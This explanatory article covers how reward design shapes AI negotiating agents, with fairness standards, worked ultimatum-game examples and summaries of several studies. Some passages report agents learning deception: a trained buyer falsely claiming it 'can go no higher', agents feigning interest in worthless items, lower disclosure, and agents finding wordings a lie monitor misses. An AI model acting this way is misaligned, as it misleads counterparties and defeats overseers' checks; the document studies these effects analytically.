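# Training AI agents to win or to deal fairly: how the reward function shapes competition and bargaining

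## Rewards, bargaining and two kinds of fairness

Developers can train an AI agent to negotiate in much the way they train a program to play chess. The program plays many times, a formula scores each attempt, and the program shifts towards whatever scored well. The developer chooses the formula, which might count only the agent's own profit, count the profit of both sides, or subtract points for a lopsided deal. This choice affects how hard the agent bargains, whether it lies and how the two sides divide the gains.

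*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a one-kilogram bag of white rice. The seller could sell it on the open market for $1, and the buyer could buy the same rice there for $2. So the seller will not accept less than $1 and the buyer will not pay more than $2. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 gap is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. At a price of $1.70, the seller is 70 cents better off than on the open market and the buyer 30 cents. The disagreement payoff, which is what each party gains if there is no deal, is zero for both because they would go back to trading on the open market.

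Now suppose the seller is an agent, a program that chooses actions, which here are the prices it asks and the messages it writes. Its policy is its learned way of choosing them in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward function, the rule that turns what happens in training into the number the agent learns to increase, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy after each batch of attempts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used this method to train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to haggle. The model bargained sixteen times over the same scenario. The algorithm ranked the results by reward, then made the choices behind the better-ranked results more likely and the choices behind the others less likely. The agent is not told why an attempt went well. If holding out for $1.90 brought more reward than settling for $1.60, the agent holds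 out more often, and it also becomes more likely to use any sentence that happened to make the buyer give way.

Their reward for a seller was zero for no deal and otherwise (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*), where *p* is the agreed price, *s* the seller's reservation price and *b* the buyer's. Selling the rice at $1.70 would earn 0.70. This is an outcome reward, which the training program computes only from the final result, so what the parties wrote to each other doesn't affect the reward for a given price.

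The agent also needs a bargaining partner. The developer can use a program that does not change, or self-play, in which the agent trains against itself or a copy of itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried both, and in their self-play runs a single policy learned both to buy and to sell.

### Why a bargain is unlike a game of chess

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) names chess, Go, poker and Atari video games as the successes that led researchers to try reinforcement learning on negotiation. But chess is a misleading model for negotiation because it is zero-sum. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. Trying to get the best possible score is therefore the same as trying to beat the opponent, and no move can make both players better off.

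Two people who bargain both want an agreement but disagree about its terms. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), from which the mathematical theory of bargaining grew, treats this as a non-zero-sum game because the two can cooperate to their mutual benefit in several ways. Both can gain from the rice sale, and both lose that gain if they fail to settle. Chang describes negotiation as both collaborative and competitive. In this view, a good negotiator looks for deals that help both sides and avoids a breakdown, but also guards against exploitation, where someone gains at another party's expense through that party's ignorance, credulity or weak position.

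So beating the other side, doing well for oneself and creating value are three different aims. The rice sale shows how an agent can achieve one without another.

| Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's lead over buyer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $1.20 | $0.20 | $0.80 | −$0.60 | $1.00 |
| Sale at $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Sale at $1.90 | $0.90 | $0.10 | +$0.80 | $1.00 |
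| No deal | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The lead is the seller's gain minus the buyer's, (*p* − *s*) − (*b* − *p*), or 2*p* − *b* − *s*. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call it the seller's advantage and keep it separate from the surplus, which does not depend on the price. A seller who wants to earn money prefers a sale at $1.20 to no sale, but one who wants only to gain more than the buyer prefers no sale, since a lead of zero is better than trailing by 60 cents. Someone who cares about the value created is indifferent between the three prices and objects only if there is no deal.

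The difference matters when judging negotiators. Suppose two sellers each meet ten such buyers. The first insists on $1.90 and closes five sales, which create $5 of value. He earns $4.50, which is $4 more than his buyers gain in total. The second sells to all ten at $1.50, creating $10 of value. He earns $5, the same as his buyers gain in total. Anyone who looked only at the closed deals would call the first seller the better negotiator, even though he earned less.

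### Four standards of fair division

Fair division is fairness of the result, judged by whether the gains are split according to a stated standard. Economists have proposed many standards, and Kıbrıs (2008) surveys the main ones in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Four are enough here, and each can be written in terms of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. In a sale, these gains are *p* − *s* for the seller and *b* − *p* for the buyer.

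| Standard | Formula | Price in the $1 to $2 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | *p* − *s* = *b* − *p* | $1.50 |
| Nash product | maximise (*p* − *s*) × (*b* − *p*) | $1.50 |
| Best result for the worst-off party | maximise the smaller of *p* − *s* and *b* − *p* | $1.50 |
| Largest total | maximise (*p* − *s*) + (*b* − *p*) | any price from $1 to $2 |

The simplest fairness rule is that both parties gain equally, but parties who each gain nothing satisfy it too. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) therefore also requires that no other available deal would leave both parties better off.

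The Nash product multiplies the two parties' gains, which at a price of *p* dollars are *p* − 1 and 2 − *p*. At $1.50 the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. At $1.90 it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and at either end of the range it is zero because one party gains nothing. The product expands to −*p*² + 3*p* − 2, whose slope, 3 − 2*p*, is zero at $1.50. The product is highest at that price, and the deal that maximises it is called the Nash bargaining solution.

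The worst-off party's gain is largest at the middle price of $1.50, where the buyer and seller gain equally. A lower price would reduce the seller's gain, and a higher price would reduce the buyer's.

The largest-total standard, by contrast, does not depend on the price. The two gains, (*p* − 1) + (2 − *p*), always add up to $1, so a sale at $1.01 meets the standard as well as a sale at $1.50. Kıbrıs notes that the rule can pick many deals at once and then needs a tie-breaker. In a sale with fixed reservation prices, it rules out only a failure to trade.

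Nash derived the product rule from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. It should not leave both parties worse off than some other available deal would. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. The outcome should not change if one party's payoff is measured in different units, or if deals the parties would not have chosen anyway are removed. Nash proved that only the product rule meets all of these conditions, and he showed that when money serves as the common measure, the rule gives both sides the same money profit. He also assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences completely. Agents in training seldom fit that description, so the $1.50 is a poor forecast of what they will agree on, but it can still serve as a benchmark. Kıbrıs distinguishes between the rule as a description of how bargainers behave and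 the rule as advice that an arbitrator might give. Fairness concerns the second use.

Three standards all give $1.50 only because each extra cent is worth the same to buyer and seller. Narahari gives an example in which this fails. Two people can share 30 million rupees if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. If both value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash product gives each 15 million. If the second person's payoff is instead the square root of the money, the first million matters to him far more than the thirtieth, and the Nash product gives him 10 million and the first person 20 million. Equal gains, worked out for the same case, would give the second person 25 million and the first 5 million, since the square root of 25 is 5. The worst-off standard picks the same split. The largest total payoff comes from giving the first person 29.75 million and the second 0.25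 million.

Goods that the parties value differently have a similar effect. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack swap possessions without money. Under the product rule, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. If Bill adds his box, the gains become 8 and 6. That is the best any trade of whole objects can do for whoever gains less, but the total falls from 17 to 14. If Bill instead gives only the book for Jack's three objects, the total reaches its maximum of 18, but Bill gains all of it and Jack gains nothing.

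Adding or equating the gains of different parties also makes the result depend on the units used to measure them. Kıbrıs works through a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate between 0 and 1. Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's payoff moves the equal-gains tariff from one half to two thirds, while the Nash solution stays at one half. Similarly, a developer who adds two agents' rewards together decides how much each side's gain counts when she chooses the reward scales.

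People disagree about which standard is right, and in the rice sale they can put off the argument, since $1.50 satisfies all four.

### The same price, honestly or not

Fair conduct is fairness of the process, which means not lying and not exploiting the other side's ignorance or weakness. Conduct can be fair or unfair whatever the split, as four versions of the rice sale illustrate.

In one negotiation, the seller truthfully says that the market would pay him $1, the buyer truthfully says that it would charge her $2, and they split the difference at $1.50. In another, the seller falsely claims that he cannot go below $1.40, the buyer falsely claims that she cannot go above $1.60, and they again meet halfway at $1.50. The second split is just as even because the two lies happened to cancel out.

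Suppose instead that each knows the other's limit. The seller asks for $1.90, and the buyer pays because she can afford it and wants his stall to stay open. The split is very uneven, but neither deceived the other. Or suppose the buyer does not know the seller's limit. He falsely tells her that another customer has offered $1.85, and she pays $1.90 to beat that offer.

The outcome reward described earlier gives the seller 0.50 in both sales at $1.50 and 0.90 in both sales at $1.90. A developer who wants even splits can change the formula so that the reward is highest at $1.50, because the division depends only on the price and the two reservation prices. But no formula using only those three numbers can distinguish the honest sale at $1.90 from the dishonest one. An outcome reward can therefore measure fair division but not fair conduct. Lying lowers such a reward only when it changes the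 result, for instance when the buyer catches the lie and walks away.

The standards of division share this limit. Kıbrıs points out that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement payoffs, however different they are otherwise. All the rules in his survey have this property, which economists call welfarism, and some economists criticise the theory for it.

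Dishonest conduct can also make the division unfair. An arbitrator might set the price halfway between the reservation prices that the parties declare. If the seller's true reservation price is $1 but he declares $1.40, and the buyer truthfully declares $2, the price is $1.70. The seller then gets 70 cents of the $1 surplus instead of the intended 50. The tariff negotiation in Kıbrıs has the same weakness. A candidate country that dislikes risk and prefers a higher tariff gets a rate of one third under the Nash rule if it admits that it dislikes risk, but one half if it pretends not to mind it. A reward for even splits therefore requires the true reservation prices. The developer knows them in a simulation because she assigned them, but in a real market she usually has only what the parties choose to tell her.

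Prices alone are not enough to judge conduct, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second language model read the whole conversation, along with both parties' true reservation prices, and rate honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means statements that are technically true but misleading, 2 (the neutral midpoint) means withholding damaging information without lying, 3 means being open while pursuing one's own interest, and 4 means helping the other side at one's own expense. They caution that words such as "lying" and "honesty" are metaphors when applied to these programs. How the scale treats silence is also debatable, since a seller who says nothing about his limit tells no lie but may still profit from the buyer's ignorance. The honesty rating was not part of the reward, which counted only the trained agent's share of the surplus.

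A reward might produce an agent that beats its counterparts, earns a lot, closes many worthwhile deals, divides the gains evenly or tells the truth. An agent that does one of these well may not do the others well. Which of them does a given reward train an agent to do?

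## What different rewards make optimal in the same bargain

This section starts with a hypothetical bargain that is simple enough to solve exactly. Agent A and a counterpart, B, can share a pie of size 1. A demands a share *x*, which leaves 1 − *x* for B. If B accepts, they divide the pie that way, and if B rejects, both get nothing. B rejects anything below a private minimum, and A knows only that this minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The calculations from this bargain are illustrations, not experimental results.

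Economists call this kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer an ultimatum game. A counterpart trying only to maximize its own share would accept anything above zero, so B's minimum represents the people and programs that reject a small share even though refusing leaves them worse off.

If A demands 0.6 or less, B gets at least 0.4, which is enough whatever its minimum. Above 0.6, B accepts with probability (1 − *x*) / 0.4. A demand of 0.7 leaves B 0.3, which meets three quarters of its possible minimums, so B accepts 75% of the time. B accepts a demand of 0.8 half the time. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), an analysis of the ultimatum game, describes the same tradeoff for the proposer, in which a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the proposer less if it is. The optimal demand has the highest average reward, counting rejections.

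### Earning, leading and winning

Suppose first that A's reward is its own share. B accepts every demand up to 0.6, so A's reward rises with its demand up to that point. Beyond 0.6 the average reward is *x*(1 − *x*) / 0.4, and its slope, (1 − 2*x*) / 0.4, is negative for every demand above one half. So A should demand exactly 0.6. A demand of 0.7 would average only 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525.

If the reward is instead A's share minus B's, or 2*x* − 1, the safe demand of 0.6 gives A a lead of 0.2. For higher demands, the average lead is (2*x* − 1)(1 − *x*) / 0.4, which peaks at 0.3125 when *x* = 0.75. B accepts that demand 62.5% of the time, giving A a lead of 0.5, and the other 37.5% of deals fail. A's average share drops from 0.6 to about 0.47 and B's from 0.4 to about 0.16, so both do worse than under the selfish reward. A takes the risk because it stands to lose only a lead of 0.2 if B rejects,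 compared with a share of 0.6 under the selfish reward.

Milder rivalry may not change the best demand. If the reward subtracts only a fraction of B's share, the best demand stays at 0.6 until that fraction passes one quarter. When the fraction is one half, the best demand rises to two thirds of the pie.

A reward for a bare win is 1 if A gets more than half of the pie and 0 otherwise. Every demand above 0.5 and up to 0.6 then wins every time, so A has no reason to prefer 0.60 to 0.51. Higher demands lose some deals without increasing the reward from the rest. The agent's habits before training may determine which demand between 0.5 and 0.6 it settles on.

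### Rewards that count the other side

A welfare-inclusive reward counts the other party's payoff as well as the agent's own. The simplest one is the sum of the two shares, which is 1 for any deal and 0 for no deal. A is therefore indifferent between all demands from 0 to 0.6.

A developer might instead count B's share at some weight *w* below 1. For demands that B is sure to accept, the reward is then *x* + *w*(1 − *x*). Even at a weight of 0.9, moving a slice from B to A raises the reward by a tenth of the slice, so A takes as much as it safely can, and its best demand is still 0.6. A developer who raised the weight gradually would see no change until it passed 1, when A's best demand would drop from 0.6 to zero, giving B the whole pie.

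Rewarding the product of the two shares works better because it makes an even split optimal. As long as B is sure to accept, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which peaks at 0.5, and demands above 0.6 only reduce it further. But an even split gives 0.25 and a demand of 0.6 gives 0.24, so an agent learning from noisy results may need many attempts to tell them apart.

Fairness shaping adds a bonus for even results or a penalty for uneven ones to the reward. Suppose A earns its own share, *x*, minus *b*(2*x* − 1) whenever it gets more than half. Each extra hundredth of the pie then adds 0.01 to A's share and 0.02*b* to its penalty, so the best demand stays at 0.6 as long as *b* is below 0.5. With *b* at 0.4, for example, a demand of 0.6 earns 0.52 and an even split earns 0.50. With *b* at 0.6, the same demand earns only 0.48, and the best demand drops to 0.5. An experimenter who adds an inequality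 penalty and sees no effect may have set it too low.

It matters that the term applies only when A gets more than half. Below an even split, 2*x* − 1 is negative, so subtracting it would give A a bonus for having less than B. With *b* above 0.5, A would then do best with nothing.

The best demand switches suddenly because the penalty is linear in the gap. If the developer penalises the squared gap instead, by *c*(2*x* − 1)², the best demand stays at 0.6 until *c* reaches 1.25, then falls gradually. It is 0.55 when *c* is 2.5, and it approaches 0.5 as *c* grows but never reaches it.

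| A's reward | Best demand | Deals that fail | A's average share | B's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 0.6 | none | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Own share minus B's | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Bare win | above 0.5, up to 0.6 | none | above 0.50, up to 0.60 | 0.40 to just under 0.50 |
| Sum of shares | anything up to 0.6 | none | 0 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 1 |
| Own share plus a weight below 1 on B's | 0.6 | none | 0.60 | 0.40 |
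| Product of shares | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Own share minus penalty, *b* below 0.5 | 0.6 | none | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Own share minus penalty, *b* above 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### A selfish demand depends on the opponent

The best demand under the own-share reward was 0.6 because of what B would accept. If B's minimum never exceeds 0.2, B is sure to accept any demand up to 0.8, so the best demand rises to 0.8. If the minimum can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the best demand is 0.5, and half the deals fail. When the minimum never exceeds 0.2, the product reward makes 0.5 the best demand, so it protects a B that would settle for little, whereas the own-share reward leaves B with only 0.2.

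This makes an even split weak evidence that an agent is fair, since a selfish agent facing demanding counterparts would propose one too. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained a small language model as the proposer in a version of the ultimatum game. Its reward was its share divided by half the pool, so an even split gave a reward of 1 and the whole pool gave 2. The return shrank by a tenth with each turn the talks took. On new scenarios, the average return rose from 0.80 to 0.99, close to the return from an immediate even split, although the reward contained no fairness term. Unlike B, the responder could make counter-proposals. The proposer's scripted opening message also asked what a fair split would be, which may have drawn both sides towards an even one.

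A demand that suits one opponent can also fail with another. Suppose A learned to demand 0.8 from counterparts whose minimum never exceeded 0.2 and then met the original B. Half its deals would fail and it would average 0.4, when 0.6 was available. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a similar drop. They trained a language model to buy products from a fixed seller and rewarded it for each deal with its share of the surplus. Against that kind of seller, it closed 92% of the feasible deals and earned an average reward of 0.77. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger model that it had not met in training, it closed 75% and earned 0.41. That was still more than twice what an untrained GPT-5.4 earned as the buyer, though the untrained model closed 91% of its deals.

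### When the total matters

The shares in every division of the pie added up to 1, so their sum could not rank one division above another. The sum can differ between divisions when the parties value things differently. In a second invented example, A and B divide three items worth 6, 3 and 1 points to A, and 5, 2 and 3 points to B.

| Items A receives | A's points | B's points | Total | Product | Worse-off party |
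|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| First and third | 7 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| First | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 5 |
| Second and third | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If B would accept anything, A maximizes its own points by taking all three items. The total is largest when each item goes to whoever values it more, which gives A 9 points and B 3. Giving A only the first item leaves A with 6 points and B with 5, which maximizes both the product of their points and the points of the worse-off party. Moving the second item from A to B lowers the total by one point but makes the division much more even.

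Even a small concern for B now changes what A does. If A's reward counts B's points at any weight above one third, A gives up the third item, which is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. The same weight had no effect when they divided the pie, where every slice was worth as much to A as to B. A linear concern for the other side therefore leads an agent to give up things that matter little to it and a lot to the other side, but it may still take everything that both value about equally.

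The table also shows a weakness in rewards that depend only on the gap between the parties. When B has 5 points, the gap is one point whether A has 6 or 4, even though the first outcome is better for A and no worse for B. A penalty on the gap is the same for both outcomes, so their rewards differ only if the reward also counts what the parties earn.

Researchers who compare group objectives report the same difference between sum and product. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses both to calculate the best result for a group and says the product prevents any player from getting nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that maximising the sum can leave a party worse off than with no deal. That would happen here if B could get 4 points by walking away, because the largest total gives B only 3. *Normative Disagreement as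 a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) adds that adding the two parties' payoffs assumes they are comparable, so the result depends on the units used to measure them.

### How an outcome reward can teach lying

The way the training algorithm assigns credit explains why training with an outcome reward should increase lying. The fact that the reward doesn't measure lying is not enough to explain an increase, because training might still leave the agent as honest as it was before.

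Policy-gradient methods make the choices behind highly rewarded attempts more likely, as in the rice example. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version that subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, divides by the spread of the rewards, and applies the result to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same credit.

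In an invented example, a seller makes four attempts to sell the same item and receives rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.4. In the first attempt, the seller falsely says that another customer has offered more. Before any scaling, each token's credit is the reward for its attempt minus the average. Every token in the first attempt therefore gets +0.2, including those in the greeting as well as those in the false claim. Tokens in the two attempts that earned 0.5 get +0.1, and those in the failed attempt get −0.4.

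Over thousands of attempts, the greeting appears in bad negotiations as often as in good ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. If the false claim tends to raise the price, it appears more often in attempts with above-average rewards, so training makes it more likely. Training would make a true and persuasive argument more likely for the same reason. An honest admission that tends to lower the price becomes less likely.

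Crediting each reply more precisely would not solve this. Jiang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much reward the rest of the conversation would bring after each possible reply, and used its predictions to score individual replies. If a lie raises the expected price, such a model gives that reply a high score, so the agent could learn the lie faster. They recorded a drop in disclosure in a game about dividing books, hats and balls, where the share of conversations in which the agent revealed what the items were worth to it fell from 71% to 57%. Withholding this information is not lying, but it is a change in conduct that the reward did not explicitly call for.

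The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues shows how selective such training can be. It received a reward of −1 for offering more than its budget, and such offers fell from about 10% of test negotiations to 0.1%. The reward did not depend on whether the buyer's statements were true. In one published negotiation, the buyer, with a budget of $56, offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. Liu and colleagues present this as persuasion, and many human buyers would say the same, but the statement was false and the buyer earned a higher reward because the statement worked.

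An outcome reward strengthens lying only if the model already lies sometimes and lying increases its reward. The evidence for the second condition is modest. *PieArena* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, found that telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share of the pie about 3 percentage points larger. The analysis covered only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it excludes any that broke down over a lie. Agents with a better reputation score than their counterparts tended to get less, which suggests that a reward for the pie share alone would do little to protect a reputation.

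Experiments on whether outcome rewards make agents more deceptive have had mixed results. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that rewarding profit made bargaining agents less honest, even with no specific reward for deceit. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a base model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to, and training it on an outcome reward that favoured the business produced no clear increase. Estimated deception rose by up to 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect, and the study links the result to its limited scale of training. An outcome reward therefore makes lying more likely only under certain conditions, and developers need to check whether those conditions hold.

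### Making a lie cost something

The developer can instead make the reward depend on the agent's conduct. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model with access to the true facts to assess how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after each message, for example about the features of a house for sale. When they included a deception measure in the reward, the trained model's dialogue was 77.6% less deceptive than that of other instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests). Like a reward for even splits, the method needs someone who knows the truth.

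If the developer catches only some lies, the penalty has to make up for the ones that get through. Suppose a lie raises a seller's reward from 0.5 to 0.6, and a monitor catches 20% of lies. The developer subtracts a penalty *F* for each lie caught and lets the deal stand. Lying then earns 0.6 − 0.2*F* on average. This is less than the 0.5 from honesty only if *F* is greater than 0.5, which is five times the gain from lying.

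In general, the penalty must exceed the gain from lying divided by the chance of catching the lie. If the monitor catches half of all lies, any penalty above 0.2 is enough. If it catches 5%, the penalty must exceed 2, twice the entire surplus. False alarms raise the required penalty. If the monitor that catches 20% of lies also accuses 5% of honest sellers, the penalty must exceed about 0.67, and honest sellers lose about 0.03 per deal on average.

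A penalty of this kind discourages lies that the monitor catches, but an agent can also avoid it by finding wordings that the monitor misses. If those wordings halve the catch rate to 10%, the penalty has to rise above 1 to keep deterring lies, and the one that was large enough at the start of training is now too small.

A buyer who catches lies can make honesty more profitable even without a monitor or penalty. If she catches 20% of lies and walks away each time, lying earns an average of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 from honesty. If she catches only 10%, lying earns 0.54. Honesty earns more only when she catches more than one lie in six, so whether a profit reward favours honesty can depend on how alert the buyer is.

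### From the optimum to a trained agent

The pie bargain lasts one round. If B remembered how A behaved, A could lose later deals by making a harsh demand or lying. Suppose the seller who gains 0.1 from a lie and is caught 20% of the time would have earned 0.5 from each later deal with the same buyer. If a buyer who catches him stops trading with him, his expected loss from lying exceeds his gain once more than one future deal is at risk. This deters a trained agent only if its training includes those later deals. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they couldn't penalize each other for past lies.

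The calculations also assume that A knows the range of B's minimums and that the developer knows what each outcome is worth to both sides. A trained agent has to discover that range by trial and error, and Liu and colleagues observed that its progress can be uneven. Over the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer's opening offers fell steeply as it learned that lower prices brought more reward. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the sellers often walked away, and a few excellent deals offset many negotiations that earned nothing. It then raised its offers and closed more deals. After round 30 it lowered them again but still reached agreement in about 90% of negotiations. If the developer had stopped training at round 20, the agent would have demanded too much even to maximize its own selfish reward.

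The training algorithm can also change which demand the agent learns to make. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used ranks instead of rewards so that a single unusual attempt could not dominate the update. In the pie example, suppose one attempt in a group demands 0.65 and all the others demand 0.6. The higher demand earns less on average, 0.57 against 0.60, but it ranks first in the group 87.5% of the time and last only 12.5%. A method that uses only ranks would therefore favour it and push the agent past the demand that earns the most.

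A reward that leaves the agent indifferent between outcomes can also stop it from learning. Mishra and colleagues show that when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, that group contributes nothing to learning. An agent that gets the same reward for any win could start out demanding between 0.51 and 0.60, win every time and never change its demands.

Training sometimes barely changes an agent even when the reward leaves plenty of room for improvement. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers of four sizes on the same reward, based mainly on the seller's own result. On a scale from −0.3 to 1, the largest improved by 0.078 and the smallest by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. When they tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, the smallest seller scored 0.036 higher than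 it had after a longer run at the original rate. At ten times the original rate, it also beat the untrained version, but mostly against the test buyer from the same model family as its training partners. They trained each version only once, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Because the reward was the same throughout, a developer could not have predicted which of these sellers she would get by working out what behavior the reward made optimal.

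## Dividing items: own points, shared points and opposed points

Researchers have tested many of these rewards in one small game. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of people to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) by typing messages. Each player had private values for the objects, totalling 10 points. Every object had value to at least one player and some had value to both, so the players could not both score 10. Once one player signalled a deal, each separately entered the division, and both scored zero if the entries conflicted. They could also give up after ten turns and score zero.

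The three-item division in the previous section was a game of this kind, except that both sets of values were visible. In Deal or No Deal, a player has to work out the other side's values from the conversation and can hide or misrepresent its own.

### Imitating people or chasing points

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations, about 80% of which ended in a deal, and trained a small neural network to predict what people wrote. This produced an agent that imitates human negotiators. They then trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The copy negotiated with the original and was rewarded only for its own points. They kept the original fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both agents learned.

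They also tried planning. Before each message, a planning agent drafts ten candidates, simulates five ways the conversation could end after each one, and sends the candidate with the highest average score. Planning needs no further training, so they could add it to either agent. The scores below count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Points against the imitation agent (agent–partner) | Deals | Points against people (agent–person) | Deals |
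|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4–5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% |
| Own points | 7.1–4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3–5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% |
| Own points with planning | 8.3–4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% |

Against its training partner, the own-points agent did much better than the imitation agent. Against people it did slightly worse, scoring 4.3 compared with the imitation agent's 4.7. Harder bargaining gained it 6.4 points per deal instead of 6.2, but it closed 9 fewer deals per hundred negotiations. Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing points beats imitation with people too, which is true of the imitation agent with planning but not of reinforcement learning alone.

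The agent that combined both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but scored no higher than the agent trained only by imitation. It failed to reach a deal in more than 40% of its negotiations.

Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures to the point-seeking agents' tactics. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked on the imitation agent, but people often preferred getting zero points to giving in. The agents also annoyed people by opening some messages with "deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human conversations, such words usually came just before the end, so the agents had probably learned that using them makes an offer more likely to be accepted.

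### Conceding something worthless

In one published conversation, the agent with both methods valued the two hats at 5 points each and the four books and the ball at nothing. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

Lewis and colleagues call this deception. The agent feigned interest in the books so that it could later give them up as an apparent compromise, though nobody had designed it to do so. But it never claimed that the books were worth anything to it, whereas the person said the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

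The final division is also fair by most of the standards described earlier, even though a doubtful tactic led to it. Of all the possible divisions, this one has the highest total, the highest product and the best result for whoever scores less. Moving one hat from the agent to the person would have taken 5 points from the agent and given the person 2.

The example is weak evidence about the reward's effect. Lewis and colleagues mention numerous such cases but don't count them or give a rate for the imitation agent or for people. The agent in the example was also planning. An agent that simulates the consequences of ten drafts will send a misleading one whenever it appears to lead to more points, even if its training rewarded only imitation.

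### Paying only for efficient deals

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) compared two rewards in a different game. Two agents decide which of six clauses to put in a contract. A clause can help or harm each agent, and each agent's helpful clauses add up to 12 points and its harmful ones to −12. The agents communicate only by exchanging strings of six ones and zeros, with a one for each clause to include, until one agent repeats the other's offer or they have made 30 offers. A neural network chooses how many entries of the last offer to change, and a fixed rule then makes the changes that most improve the agent's own score.

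The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The reward that Sunder and colleagues call prosocial is also the agent's own points, but only if the deal is optimal, meaning that both agents score above zero and neither could score higher without the other scoring lower. Any other deal gives −0.5 under the prosocial reward, and failing to agree gives −0.5 under both.

The prosocial reward therefore never adds the partner's points to the agent's own. It is higher for an optimal deal that gives the agent 11 points and its partner 1 than for an optimal deal that gives each of them 8. It rules out waste and deals that leave the partner with nothing, but it does not favour an even split.

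The agents trained in pairs, so the two rewards produced four kinds of agent, defined by the agent's own reward and its training partner's. In the table, the letter in brackets is the partner's reward, P for prosocial and S for selfish. Scores are fractions of the 12-point maximum, and each row averages 30,000 negotiations. If every pair found the deal with the highest combined score, the average would be 0.70 per agent.

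| Agent A | Agent B | Trained together | Deals | Optimal deals | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (P) | Prosocial (P) | yes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Selfish (S) | Selfish (S) | yes | 88.3% | 74.9% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Selfish (P) | Prosocial (S) | yes | 91.9% | 86.7% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Selfish (P) | Selfish (S) | no | 59.0% | 55.8% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Prosocial (P) | Prosocial (S) | no | 98.0% | 62.6% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
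| Prosocial (P) | Selfish (S) | no | 90.0% | 69.8% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Selfish (P) | Prosocial (P) | no | 90.4% | 64.3% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Selfish (S) | Prosocial (S) | no | 93.0% | 69.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The selfish agent outscored the prosocial one in all four mixed pairings. When both agents had the same reward, the outcome depended heavily on whether they had trained together. The selfish pair that trained together agreed 88% of the time because one had learned to yield. When the tougher of the two met a selfish agent from another pair, they agreed only 59% of the time.

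Prosocial agents from different pairs almost always agreed, but more than a third of their negotiations ended without an optimal deal. Even agents that had trained together sometimes agreed too easily. In one published negotiation, two prosocial agents included a clause in their deal that lowered each agent's score by a point.

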